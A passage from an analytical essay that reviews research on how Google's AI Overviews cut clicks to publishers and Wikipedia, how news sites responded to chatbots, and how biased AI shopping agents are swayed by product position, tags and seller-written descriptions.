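The formula has a term for prior automation, *cA*, but *A* measures only the automation in place before AI agents arrived. Repricing software may well have kept spreading since then. If it spread fastest in the markets that were losing readers, the formula would wrongly attribute its effects to the loss of readers, so researchers need to measure ordinary automation every year.

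### Did automated trading make share prices less informative?

Stock markets went through a similar change earlier, when software took over most trading in American shares during the 2000s. Economists have since asked whether prices still reflect what companies are worth, usually by testing how well a share's price predicts the company's later profits. Like *R*, this test measures whether a market still tracks what it is supposed to track.

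The first results were encouraging. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange automated its price quotes for some shares before others. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) used this staggered start and found that algorithmic trading made large companies' shares cheaper to trade and their quotes more informative. *Have Financial Markets Become More Informative?* (Bai, Philippon and Savov, 2016) found that the share prices of large American companies had become better since 1960 at predicting profits three to five years ahead.

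*Where Has All the Data Gone?*, by Maryam Farboodi and colleagues (2022), found this improvement among large, fast-growing companies, but the prices of small companies had become no more informative or even less so. *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, by Brian Weller (2018), found that shares with more algorithmic trading reflected less of a company's news before its earnings announcement. A plausible reason is that fast software can detect investors who have paid for research and then trade on the same information itself, which makes research less profitable.

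Share prices still reflected the facts about companies after trading was automated, but automation seems to have spread existing information faster while reducing the reward for finding more. Something similar could happen on the web if agents compared every boot review in seconds and nobody earned enough to test new boots. The comparison makes the web look safer than it is in one way, because the owner of a trading program loses money when it misprices a company, but a website's owner may lose nothing by misjudging readers if the site's income no longer depends on them.

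### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

To show that AI has reduced human attention to websites, a study must compare people affected by a change that AI caused with people who were not affected. Agarwal and Sen (2026) created an unaffected group in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that Google places on its results page, usually above the links.

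Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension in January 2026. For two weeks the extension did one of three things, chosen at random for each person:

- 396 people saw Google as usual, with AI Overviews.
- 374 people saw Google without them. The extension removed each overview and moved the links up to fill the gap, and over 95% of people in these first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.
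- 295 people went to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, whenever they searched.

Agarwal and Sen published a first draft in April and a revision in June. PPC Land reports the revision's figures. The table compares the first two groups on searches that triggered an overview or would have triggered one. "Clicks" are clicks on unpaid links to other websites.

| Result | April draft | June revision |
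|---|---|---|
| Searches of all kinds | 70,132 | 68,089 |
| Clicks per search with the overview | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Clicks per search without it | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Reduction in clicks | 38% | 39.8% |
| Searches ending without a click, with the overview | 72% | 73% |
| Searches ending without a click, without it | 54% | 54% |

On searches that never triggered an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. The groups also made about the same number of searches, so people weren't making up for fewer clicks per search by searching more.

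The 38% applies only to the searches with overviews, which were about 42% of the total. Across all searches in the April draft, people made 0.52 clicks per search with overviews switched on and 0.64 with them switched off, a reduction of 19%. Part of that gap comes from a small difference, probably due to chance, on searches that don't trigger overviews. Without that difference, the reduction is about 16%.

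Clicks on sponsored links stayed flat at 0.02 per search. Google therefore seems to have kept its advertising clicks while sending fewer readers to other sites. However, people click on advertisements so rarely that the study could have missed a modest change.

Almost all of the lost clicks came from overviews at the top of the page. Where the overview appeared lower down, removing it made no difference. But Google decides where the overview goes, and may put it lower for searches where people would click anyway. In the June revision, the effect came from searches for information, and Agarwal and Sen couldn't detect one for searches aimed at buying something. So an overview might reduce visits to a boot-review site from people asking how walking boots should fit, without reducing visits to a shop from people looking to buy a pair.

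Agarwal and Sen found no sign that the remaining clicks are worth more, which Google has argued. Visitors who arrived with overviews switched on were just as likely as those with overviews off to leave within ten seconds or press the back button, and they stayed about as long. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen note that links inside the overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks.

After two weeks, the first two groups gave practically identical ratings for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take traffic from publishers without measurably improving the user's experience. The ratings fit that conclusion, but they could easily miss a small benefit. Most people hadn't noticed whether they had overviews, and someone who saves ten seconds on a search may not rate Google any higher two weeks later.

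The AI Mode results are harder to interpret because many people dropped out. Some removed the extension, and others installed a different one that forced Google back to plain links. Those who stayed made 0.36 clicks per search and, according to PPC Land, rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower on a five-point scale. The people who disliked AI Mode most had presumably left, so the true drop in satisfaction was probably larger. The click figure may be too high, because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search. They treat this part of the experiment as exploratory.

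*AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), the trial's registration, lists a target of about 1,500 participants. The shortfall matters little, because the researchers had calculated that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks. A bigger limit is that all the participants were desktop users from a single survey panel, while many people search on their phones.

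### How many readers did English Wikipedia lose?

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studied a single website, Wikipedia, over a longer period and without random assignment. Google began testing AI Overviews on some American searches on 22 March 2024, released them to everyone in the US on 15 May, and extended them to India, Japan, Indonesia and Brazil on 15 August. Before the August expansion, readers of English Wikipedia were far more likely to see AI Overviews than readers of the Hindi, Japanese, Indonesian and Portuguese editions.

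The study compared daily views in the 146 days before 22 March with those in the 146 days after it, for 52,262 English articles and their counterparts in the other four languages. Using difference-in-differences, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that the average English article lost 221 more views a day than its counterparts did, or about 15% of its earlier daily views.

Their summary statistics show why this figure needs care. The last two columns follow from the averages they report.

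| Edition | Daily views per article, before | After | Change | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −242 | −17% |
| Japanese | 262 | 239 | −23 | −9% |
| Portuguese | 102 | 92 | −10 | −10% |
| Hindi | 117 | 72 | −45 | −38% |
| Indonesian | 72 | 52 | −19 | −27% |

English lost by far the most views, but Hindi and Indonesian lost a much larger share of theirs, in countries that didn't yet have AI Overviews. A few very popular pages don't explain these losses, because daily views of the median Hindi article also fell, from 24 to 15.

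Taken together, the four comparison editions fell from about 153 views per article to 133, or 13.5%, while English fell 16.6%. English lost far more views per article, 242 against 21, but it kept 83.4% of its views and the others kept 86.5%, so proportionally it did only about 3.5% worse.

The right comparison depends on what would have happened without AI. Suppose that something unrelated, such as the end of the school year, had cut every edition's readership by 13.5%. An English article would have lost about 197 views a day, and an article in another language about 21. Under the absolute method, the difference of 176 views would count as the effect of AI Overviews, which is four-fifths of the effect Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found.

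They give three reasons for preferring absolute changes. Publishers earn money from views, so they care about how many views they lose. Proportional methods based on logarithms can give too much weight to pages with very few readers. Recent work has also shown that such methods can reverse the sign of an effect when the two groups differ greatly in size, as they do here.

The last two are good reasons to avoid a simple logarithm, but they don't rule out every proportional method. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan ran two that deal with these problems. Both gave statistically significant falls, one of 3.5% and the other, which gave popular articles more weight, of 8.1%. The argument about publishers' income concerns how to report a loss, not how to estimate it. A 3.5% fall can also be reported in views, as a loss of about 44 a day for an average English article instead of 221.

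The result also held without the test period, with views added up by week, and with only the 5,187 articles that were popular both in English and in another language. These checks all used absolute changes, so they don't show whether using absolute changes was the right choice.

In a further check, daily views of English were already falling faster before March, by about an extra half a view with each passing day, though this trend narrowly missed statistical significance. If it was real and continued, it would account for about 73 of the 221 views. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also allowed for modest departures from the earlier trend in the weekly data and still found a fall.

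The timing of the loss is also a little suspicious. Leaving out the test period raises the estimate only from 221 views a day to 244, which implies a loss of about 180 a day during the test. Only some American searches showed overviews then, so most of the loss should have come after 15 May.

The experiment by Agarwal and Sen offers a rough cross-check. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite estimates that search supplies 70–80% of Wikipedia's visits and that overviews appeared on about 18% of searches in 2025. If each overview removed 38% of clicks, Wikipedia would lose about 5% of its views, or about 12% if overviews appeared on 42% of searches. Both numbers would be higher if overviews are more common on the factual questions that lead to Wikipedia, which may well be the case. But many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the US and couldn't have seen an overview in this period, which would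 reduce the loss. A loss of 15% is therefore unlikely, and 3.5% to 8% looks more believable.

The direction of the effect is probably right. English views of articles about culture fell by 19.6% and those about science and technology by only 7.4%, which is what one would expect if a short summary replaces a page about a film star more easily than a page about a theorem. (These are the plain falls in English views, before subtracting what happened in the other languages.)

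### What neither study could measure

Both studies measured reallocated attention, since people who read an overview are still reading, but on Google's page. Neither study looked for or found activity that involved no person.

These studies also cover only the first step in the attention claim's causal chain. Agarwal and Sen followed people for two weeks, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan followed articles for less than five months after the change. That is long enough for readers to stop clicking, but publishers would hardly have had time to rethink what they publish.

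The browser experiment couldn't show whether publishers had responded to their lost income by neglecting readers, even if it ran for ten years, because both groups visited the same web. The people without overviews would find the same neglected pages as everyone else. Those 374 people were also far too small a part of any site's audience to influence its editors.

Google could run the missing experiment by choosing topics at random, instead of people, and hiding overviews on those topics from everyone for a year or two. If boots were chosen and tents were not, publishers of boot reviews might keep their search traffic while publishers of tent reviews lost some of theirs. Researchers could then check which publishers kept up with what people wanted. Google has little reason to do this, so outsiders need a second-best design.

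### A triple comparison

Outsiders could make three comparisons at once: between years before and after AI Overviews, between topics where overviews are common and those where they are rare, and between sites that depend on advertising and those that don't. Each comparison controls for some of the other causes.

Comparing each site with itself over time removes fixed differences between sites. Comparing topics removes changes that affected the whole web, such as the spread of repricing software or a general fall in advertising prices. Comparing ways of funding removes changes in the topic itself. For example, if interest in a hobby faded for reasons unrelated to AI, that would affect its subscription magazines as well as its free websites.

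Here is an invented example, using *R*, the measure of how much supply follows people's wants.

| Sites | *R* before | *R* after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed topics, funded by advertising | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Exposed topics, other funding | 0.70 | 0.62 | −0.08 |
| Unexposed topics, funded by advertising | 0.60 | 0.53 | −0.07 |
| Unexposed topics, other funding | 0.70 | 0.67 | −0.03 |

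The fall of 0.20 in the first row cannot all be attributed to AI Overviews. In the exposed topics, advertising-funded sites did worse than the others by 0.12. They also did worse by 0.04 in the unexposed topics, perhaps because advertising was still affecting them as it had before. Subtracting the second gap from the first leaves 0.08 that neither the topic nor the funding explains by itself.

The 0.08 measures only the extra harm from depending on attention for money, the effect represented by *g* in the formula that included funding. Subscription sites in the exposed topics lose visits from Google too, and if those losses also made them less responsive, the subtraction would remove that part of the harm. If both kinds of site in the exposed topics lost 40% of their human visits and sites in the unexposed topics lost none, *g* would be 0.08/0.4, or 0.2.

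Researchers should decide which topics count as exposed before they look at how those topics fared. They could measure exposure as the share of a topic's searches that show an overview at the top of the page, since overviews lower down took no clicks from websites in the experiment. Researchers should take the list of searches from 2022, because people may have changed what they ask Google since then.

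Sites funded by something other than advertising can also depend on audience size. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research showing that the size of its audience affects how much volunteers contribute. The safest comparison sites are those whose writers are paid the same however many people read them, such as sites that publish manufacturers' manuals or health service guides.

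The design needs a lot of data. Suppose researchers measure each of the four changes with a standard error, the usual measure of random uncertainty, of 0.03. Combining four independent changes doubles the standard error to 0.06, so a result of 0.08 could easily be chance. Researchers would need about four times as many sites in every group to bring the combined standard error back to 0.03.

Researchers should also run the same calculation on earlier years, such as 2019 to 2022, before AI Overviews existed. If the result for those years isn't close to zero, the later result may only be the continuation of an older trend.

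One confound would remain after all of this. The technology that answers readers' questions also writes cheap articles, most easily on topics where a short summary is enough, and advertising-funded sites have the strongest reason to publish them. So AI writing could make these same sites less responsive, on the same topics and in the same years, even if they hadn't lost any readers.

To separate lost human attention from the ordinary growth of automation, researchers would need sites that had the same writing tools but lost different numbers of readers. Google's staggered launches of AI Overviews provide some, because publishers in Japan could use AI to write articles for months before their readers saw the overviews. Britain may provide others, because its competition regulator has told Google to give publishers more control over whether their content appears in Google's AI search features,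 and Google has begun testing an opt-out, as Shrivastava reports. But opting out may not bring readers back, since Google can still show a summary drawn from other sites. The publishers who opt out will also be the ones who expect to gain from it, so the launch dates are the better test.

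## What publishers, sellers and AI agents do when fewer people look

The attention claim and the purchasing-power account disagree about whether publishers and sellers go on following people's wants after readers leave.

There is much less evidence about how suppliers respond than about readers leaving. The main study of publishers covers a period before Google launched AI Overviews. Most research on shopping agents tests them in imitation shops, although one study from November 2026 follows real shoppers.

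### Do editors follow their readers?

Newsrooms can stop responding to readers' interest only if they responded to it before. Sen and Yildirim (2015) tested whether stories on a large Indian newspaper's website got more coverage because their first articles drew more clicks. They couldn't rely on a simple correlation, because important stories attract both readers and reporters.

They therefore looked for events that change how many people go online without changing how important the news is. Rain keeps people indoors, where they are more likely to read news online, and power cuts keep them offline. If stories that break on rainy days stay in the news longer, the extra clicks are probably the reason.

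Yildirim told Knowledge at Wharton that about 700 extra clicks led to about three more days of coverage, or about three more articles. The effect appeared for subjects such as politics and business but not for entertainment or sport, so following clicks didn't fill the paper with celebrity stories. The method is imperfect because heavy rain can be news in itself.

This result measures how much editors rely on clicks, not how well they serve readers. Rain can bring a story about a budget vote more clicks without making anyone care more about the vote. An editor who kept covering the story because of those clicks was following a signal that had little to do with what readers wanted. The result therefore supports the idea that visits influence what publishers make, but also the view that visits are a poor guide to what readers want.

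Other newsrooms may rely less on clicks. *On Metrics-Driven Homepages* followed the homepages of 14 news organisations for two months and found that the most popular stories were often not the most prominent, and that a story's popularity had only a limited effect on where editors put it later. An editor might still order follow-ups to a popular story while keeping an unpopular one at the top of the page. But if most editors work like those in the study, newsrooms have less to lose when the clicks disappear.

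Researchers can repeat such measurements. *How Social Media Metrics Shape News Production* (2026) replicates Mukerjee and colleagues' earlier study of how strongly news outlets respond to engagement on Facebook. The Indian study would be especially useful to repeat every year, at newspapers that have lost different shares of their readers. Researchers should count the extra articles that follow a 10% rise in clicks, rather than a rise of 700 clicks, because 700 clicks are a bigger share of a smaller audience.

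If the attention claim is right, this response should fade fastest at newspapers whose income no longer depends on visits. It might also fade because editors have found a better guide, such as requests from subscribers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure *R*, the responsiveness of supply to what people want, at the same newspapers.

### How news publishers responded to chatbots

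In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2026) examined 30 large news sites, including CNN, the BBC and the *New York Times*. Their main analysis covers the period from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the launch of AI Overviews in May 2024. They combined traffic estimates from SimilarWeb and Semrush, browsing records from a panel of American households, archived web pages and job advertisements.

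From mid-2023, about 75% of the publishers told OpenAI to keep at least one of its crawlers off their sites, using robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may fetch. The share was below 60% among the 500 largest news sites and below 10% among top retailers. The difference between publishers and retailers makes sense, because people may not visit a publisher's site if a chatbot has already retold the article, but they may buy a pair of boots from a shop after a chatbot describes them.

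Publishers started blocking in different weeks, so Zhao and Berman could compare the change in visits at each publisher that blocked with the change at those that hadn't yet blocked or never did. Visits fell by about 7% in the six weeks after blocking.

| Source of data | Estimated change in weekly visits | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
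| Household panel | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

The household panel matters most because it records only people. Its estimate is close to the others but is also consistent with no effect. The estimates stop being statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and Zhao and Berman found no fall at sites ranked between 101 and 500.

They suspect that chatbots mentioned the publishers that blocked crawlers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. The fall may be real, but this explanation is doubtful because six weeks seems too short for blocking to have that effect. OpenAI's GPTBot, for example, collects text for training, and blocking it can't change a model that OpenAI has already trained. Chatbots also sent publishers few visitors at the time.

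For the attention claim, publishers' decision to block crawlers is more informative than the effect of blocking on traffic. A publisher that no longer needed human readers would have little reason to protect its articles from a rival for those readers' attention, and would sell the text instead. Widespread blocking therefore suggests that publishers still depended on people in 2023 and 2024. However, Zhao and Berman note that some may have blocked crawlers to strengthen their position in later negotiations over licences, which would be a step towards depending on sales to AI companies.

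Zhao and Berman also counted the parts of each archived page and compared the changes with those at 100 large retail sites.

| Part of the page | Change relative to retailers | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons and forms | +68% | Yes |
| Advertising and targeting technology | +50% | Yes |
| Images, video and other media | +41% | No |
| Markup for articles and sections | −31% | Borderline |

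Zhao and Berman interpret these changes as a move towards richer content that chatbots can't easily copy. The counts support this only in part. Publishers added many new image files, but images and video didn't grow significantly faster on their pages than on retailers' pages. A new button might belong to an interactive map, but it might equally be for subscribing or accepting cookies. The number of text pages didn't grow either, so these publishers were not filling their sites with cheap AI-written articles.

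The growth in advertising technology counts against the attention claim for this period. Publishers were trying to earn more from each human visit, so their income still depended on people looking. Readers may still have been worse off, with more advertisements to get past, but that is an older harm caused by selling attention.

The hiring figures are largely inconclusive. Publishers' job postings, both editorial and other, had been falling since the pandemic. After November 2022, monthly postings for writers and editors fell more slowly than those for other jobs, a difference of about 7.6 postings. Zhao and Berman therefore found no sign that publishers were cutting editorial hiring in particular, but they did not find that it held steady.

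Even steady hiring wouldn't show that a newsroom was responsive to its readers. Five new editors could write about whatever readers were asking or produce text for AI companies to license, and the job advertisements might look the same. A shrinking newsroom could also follow its readers more closely than before. Because job postings count vacancies, a newspaper that keeps replacing staff who leave looks as if it is growing.

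Both accounts predict that publishers will try to attract readers as long as they depend on them, so this study does little to distinguish between the accounts. Its methods would be more informative if applied to the years after May 2024, when search began sending publishers fewer visitors.

### What AI agents choose

The weaker version of the attention claim is that sellers will learn to appeal to agents in ways that harm the agents' users. That can happen only if agents respond to things that don't matter to the people they shop for. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built an imitation shop called ACES to test whether agents do this.

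The shop showed an agent eight products in two rows of four, with details copied from Amazon listings. There were eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. The agent was told to pick something that would suit a typical person. The researchers made 500 versions of each category by randomly shuffling the products' positions, assigning tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", and slightly changing prices, ratings and review counts. Because these changes were random, differences in product quality could not explain their effects on the agent's choices.

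They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each feature adds to or subtracts from a product's score. Adding *x* to the score multiplies the odds of choosing the product by *e* to the power *x*. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" tag added 1.06, which multiplies the odds by 2.9. If the agent chose a product 10% of the time without the tag, it would choose it 24% of the time with the tag.

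The table shows what several changes would do to such a product. The rows for position and price follow from the published estimates.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
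| Bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product up one row increased its sales far more than a 10% price cut did, and the seller could then roughly double the price without losing sales. GPT-4.1 chose more often from the far left column, Claude from the middle and Gemini from the right. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when they received a plain list of product data instead of a web page.

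Some of these habits probably help shoppers. Agents were less likely to choose products that someone had paid to promote, and they were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers in earlier research. The researchers assigned the "Overall Pick" tag at random, so in the experiment it was no guide to quality. A real shop may give such a tag to products that sell well and are rarely returned, so trusting it could help the user. Favouring the top row could also help if the shop puts its better products there.

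The models also followed simple instructions almost perfectly when a user specified a brand, a colour or a budget. They were worse at noticing small advantages on their own. When eight products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. GPT-4.1 also missed a slightly cheaper product about 9% of the time. The models made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger, so most of the errors would have made little difference to the user.

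Allouah and colleagues then tested whether a seller could exploit the agents' preferences. They gave a second AI the listings and sales figures and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. The rewrite made no detectable difference in three-quarters of cases, but the largest gain was 23.6 points, for an iPhone cover.

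This shows that sellers could profit by writing for agents, as both accounts would expect. But it doesn't show that buyers lose, because a clearer description of what the product does would help a person too, and the experiment didn't measure whether the winning products were any good.

### Newer models and the price of a slogan

Agents change quickly. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official one, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, so tests of 2025 models may be a poor guide to later ones.

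*Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested newer models on choosing software tools instead of consumer goods. Given two neutrally worded listings, GPT-5.4-mini chose the first about 97% of the time in one study and 86% in another, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second about 80% of the time. Heavy praise in a listing raised its share of choices by 43 percentage points with GPT-5.4-mini and 44 with the smaller GPT-5.4-nano. Invented statistics and endorsements had no effect beyond that of plain boasting.

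One of its tests comes closer to measuring harm, because it counts mistakes a user would notice. GPT-5.4-nano chose a tool whose stated limit was too small for the task 51% of the time, compared with 21% for GPT-5.4-mini. But both are small, cheap models, and larger ones may do better.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured such influence in money. They showed an agent two matched products, added a sales line to one, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The price increase is the sales line's value to the seller.

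The price equivalents of six of the sales lines ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, although all six looked equally powerful at equal prices, where each won at least 95% of trials. On a $150 pair of boots, that range would be $2.40 to $32. These tests used headphones and coffee machines, and the main model was GPT-4o, which is now old.

A high price equivalent isn't always a mistake by the agent. If 100,000 customers really chose a product, that is useful information and might be worth paying for. The mistake is clearer when two descriptions state the same fact. One product had the line "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other had "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The positive wording earned one of the largest premiums, although it gave the buyer no reason to pay more.

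### Would the same person have chosen better?

A biased agent is evidence for the attention claim only if its user ends up worse off than if she had shopped for herself. Suppose the woman who wants boots would find a pair worth $170 to her after half an hour of browsing. An agent that searches far more widely might find a pair worth $190 to her, but choose one worth $180 because it was in the top row. The agent would be biased, but she would still be $10 better off.

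People have biases too. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, cite earlier experiments in which the first of two products had an advantage of around 30% when people chose between them. In one of the few direct comparisons of people and models, they gave 17 models and 30 people the same 50 pairs of products, sometimes adding a line such as "This product is a best seller!" to one product in the pair. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen, for people and for three of the models.

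| Feature | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen first | 4.0 | 16.7 | −9.2 | −2.0 |
| Higher rating | 5.0 | 61.8 | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Lower price | 9.4 | 24.5 | 32.5 | 33.8 |
| Persuasive line or offer | 9.9 | 13.4 | 37.2 | 31.2 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are much more biased than people. Their results support this for persuasive lines, which moved Claude and Gemini at least three times as far as people, but not generally for product order. In the only condition that people also faced, neither the people nor 13 of the 17 models showed a statistically significant effect of order. Order affected the models more when the researchers matched the products' ratings, but they didn't test people on that version.

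Users may want agents to respond strongly to ratings and prices, though customer ratings are often a poor guide to quality. Some of the "persuasive" lines also offered real benefits, such as free shipping or a free second item. When the researchers told agents that the user didn't trust experts, expert recommendations almost stopped influencing their choices. Users can therefore remove some of the bias by stating their preferences.

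The human figures are hard to interpret. Thirty people showed no detectable preference for cheaper or better-rated products, but they may have been following their own tastes or clicking quickly to finish the task. Someone who clicked at random would appear to have no biases. The experiment shows that agents are easier to sway than people, but not whether agents or people buy better products.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises an experiment by Salvi and colleagues that comes closer to the right test. The 2,012 participants each chose an e-book, and the researchers randomly picked which books counted as sponsored. People chose the sponsored books much more often when an AI actively promoted them in conversation than when the books only had good placement in ordinary search results. The researchers then let participants exchange their book for $1, and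 those who had talked to the persuasive AI weren't significantly less likely to keep the book.

The AI changed what people chose without measurably making them less happy with it. The $1 test is crude, because a reader who ended up with a book worth $3 to them instead of one worth $8 would still keep it. The finding is mildly reassuring about a bad case, in which the AI's job was to sell.

The Visa test, in which 57% of agents' purchases suited the user, had no human comparison. It therefore doesn't show whether the agents chose better or worse than people would have when shopping for the same television and laptop.

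*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes a better experiment, which nobody had run when the paper appeared. Researchers would randomly assign a shop's real visitors to one of three AIs: one that puts the buyer first, the same AI with instructions to sell, or a model trained for sales. They would measure revenue and also count returns, complaints and purchases that didn't fit the buyer's needs. The design needs a fourth group who shop without AI, because otherwise it can only compare one agent with another.

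The people in that fourth group should also be free to shop as they normally would. In the theoretical model of *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), people without AI consider only the products that a platform hosts, while AI also finds products elsewhere. An experiment that gives people and AI the same eight products rules out this advantage, the main one Shahidi and colleagues expect from agents.

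### When platforms and sellers both learn to exploit agents

A platform decides where a product appears and a seller decides how to describe it, so both can exploit the same AI agent. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates what might happen if each learned to do so without talking to the other.

In the simulation, six sellers offer products of different quality at fixed prices. The platform decides how much to rank products by sellers' payments instead of quality, and which products get a badge. It can also show a decoy, a poor option that makes another look better. Sellers decide how much to bid for a good position and how hard to work on their descriptions. Over 20,000 rounds, the platform and the sellers try different actions and learn to repeat the profitable ones.

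The buyer in this market is a formula standing in for an AI agent:

score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias

The agent is more likely to buy a product with a higher score. A place in the top three adds 0.90 to the score, and first place adds another 0.40. A badge adds 1.20, and a description written to sway agents can add as much as 1.50. The user's gain is the product's quality minus its price.

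| Who learns to exploit the agent | User's average gain | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Sellers by themselves do no harm, because those with better products earn more per sale and can spend more on their descriptions. Once the platform sells positions, the seller of a poor product can buy the top spot, and a persuasive description then helps the product sell. The combined loss is 37.1%, more than twice the sum of the two separate effects (17.4%).

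These results depend heavily on the simulated agent being nearly indifferent between products. Raising a product's price from 0.32 to 0.49, the full price range in the simulation, would cut the agent's odds of choosing it by only 5%. Allouah and colleagues' estimates imply that the same increase would cut a real agent's odds by 50% to 60%.

Affonso justifies the large position effects with a finding from the ACES experiments that Claude Sonnet 4 picked from the top half of the page 77% of the time. The estimates for Gemini 2.5 Flash imply only about 59%. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality, the extra harm from platform and sellers acting together fell from 19.7 to 10.6 percentage points, so this harm doesn't depend entirely on the original weights.

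The simulation also doesn't include anyone who shops without an agent. The 37% loss is measured against an agent that trusts the ranking on a platform that ranks honestly. With the published weights, an agent free of every bias would gain its user only about 0.14, barely more than picking at random and less than the 0.191 that the exploited agent gets. A person who always found the best product would gain 0.41. Whether delegation hurts people in this market therefore depends on how well they would have chosen on their own, which the simulation doesn't model.

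The model also limits competition. Sellers can't cut their prices, buyers can't leave for another platform, and the platform earns money only from bids, so it loses nothing by recommending poor products. Even so, sellers' tactics still helped buyers when bids made up two-thirds of the ranking, but harmed them when the ranking depended on bids alone. Affonso tested nothing in between, so it is unclear at what point the tactics become harmful.

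The simulation shows that harm could arise without any agreement between the companies involved, though such an agreement is what competition authorities would normally look for. It can't show how likely this harm is in a real market.

### What real shoppers do with an AI's answer

Most people still look at a product before they buy it. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Straight to the Product*, linked volunteers' chatbot conversations to their later visits to 20 large online retailers, from February to October 2026. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject.

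The researchers studied people who hadn't visited the shop in the past week. Of every 100 answers that named a specific product there, 2.07 led to a visit to that product's page within a day, compared with 0.02 in the same people's earlier weeks. On days when these shoppers opened any product page at the shop, 44% looked at a product from their own answer. When the researchers swapped in a similar answer that someone else had received, the share fell to 1.5%.

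People who ask about a watch may already have one in mind, so the answer may not have caused every visit. But visits didn't rise when the same people were equally active online and had received no such answer. Shoppers had also named only 8% of the matched products themselves earlier in the conversation.

The chatbot therefore influences what people look at, but they still browse for themselves. Shoppers viewed two or more products in 31% of visits after an answer, compared with 26% of their other visits. The chatbot has redirected their attention, but they can still notice that the recommended boots look flimsy or that a better pair costs less. Iannelli and Ai recorded visits, not purchases, so they couldn't see how often people overruled the chatbot. Affonso's simulation suggests that this check helps but doesn't remove the problem, since buyers who overrode half of the agent's choices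 still lost 15%.

### Can competition correct biased agents?

Competition might correct some biases without anyone checking. An agent may favor a pair of boots because the seller calls it a best seller, but once every seller does this, the phrase no longer helps the agent tell the boots apart. Buecheler and colleagues cite research in which AI search assistants recommended every product less often as more sellers tried to manipulate the assistants. Sellers might welcome a rule that stopped all of them from trying. Buyers would gain little from the contest, since sellers would spend money on it that could have gone into better boots.

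Competition between AI companies seems more likely to fix mistakes that users can see. Allouah and colleagues found that newer models were better at keeping to a budget and at spotting the cheapest of several identical products. Users can easily notice when an agent fails at either task. They are much less likely to notice that it favors products in the top row, and the strong order effects in the 2026 models suggest that nobody has fixed this yet. Affonso adds that one trick can sway the same agent no matter who is using it, whereas people differ in what sways them. Frequent model updates make such tricks less reliable, but they don't make the next model fairer.

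Sellers also need to learn what people want, and chatbots may already be making that harder. Iannelli and Ai found that 89% of visits after a chatbot's recommendation showed no sign of coming through the chatbot's link, and more than half followed an ordinary web search. In their invented example, a shopper asks a chatbot for a light running watch with at least 30 hours of GPS. The chatbot names one, she searches for it by name, and the shop records a visit from a search engine.

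Suppose a shopper asks an AI agent for a watch with good battery life, then looks at one the shop sells. The shop learns that she looked at the watch, but not that battery life was the reason. If she had typed her requirements into the shop's own search box, it could have stocked more watches like that one. Now only the AI company knows what she asked for, so a seller can respond more slowly to what its customers want even when it has every incentive to follow them.

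## How long the effects would take to appear

A boot-review site could lose half its readers in a month and still give good advice for years, because its old reviews would stay online and most would still be right. Anyone who tested the attention claim during those years would find little effect, whether or not the claim was true. Supporters who answer a disappointing result with "too early" therefore need to work out how long a wait is reasonable.

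### A chain of delays

Lost attention would reach people in four steps, and each would probably be slower than the one before.

1. Visits fall within weeks. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews reduced clicks within two weeks.
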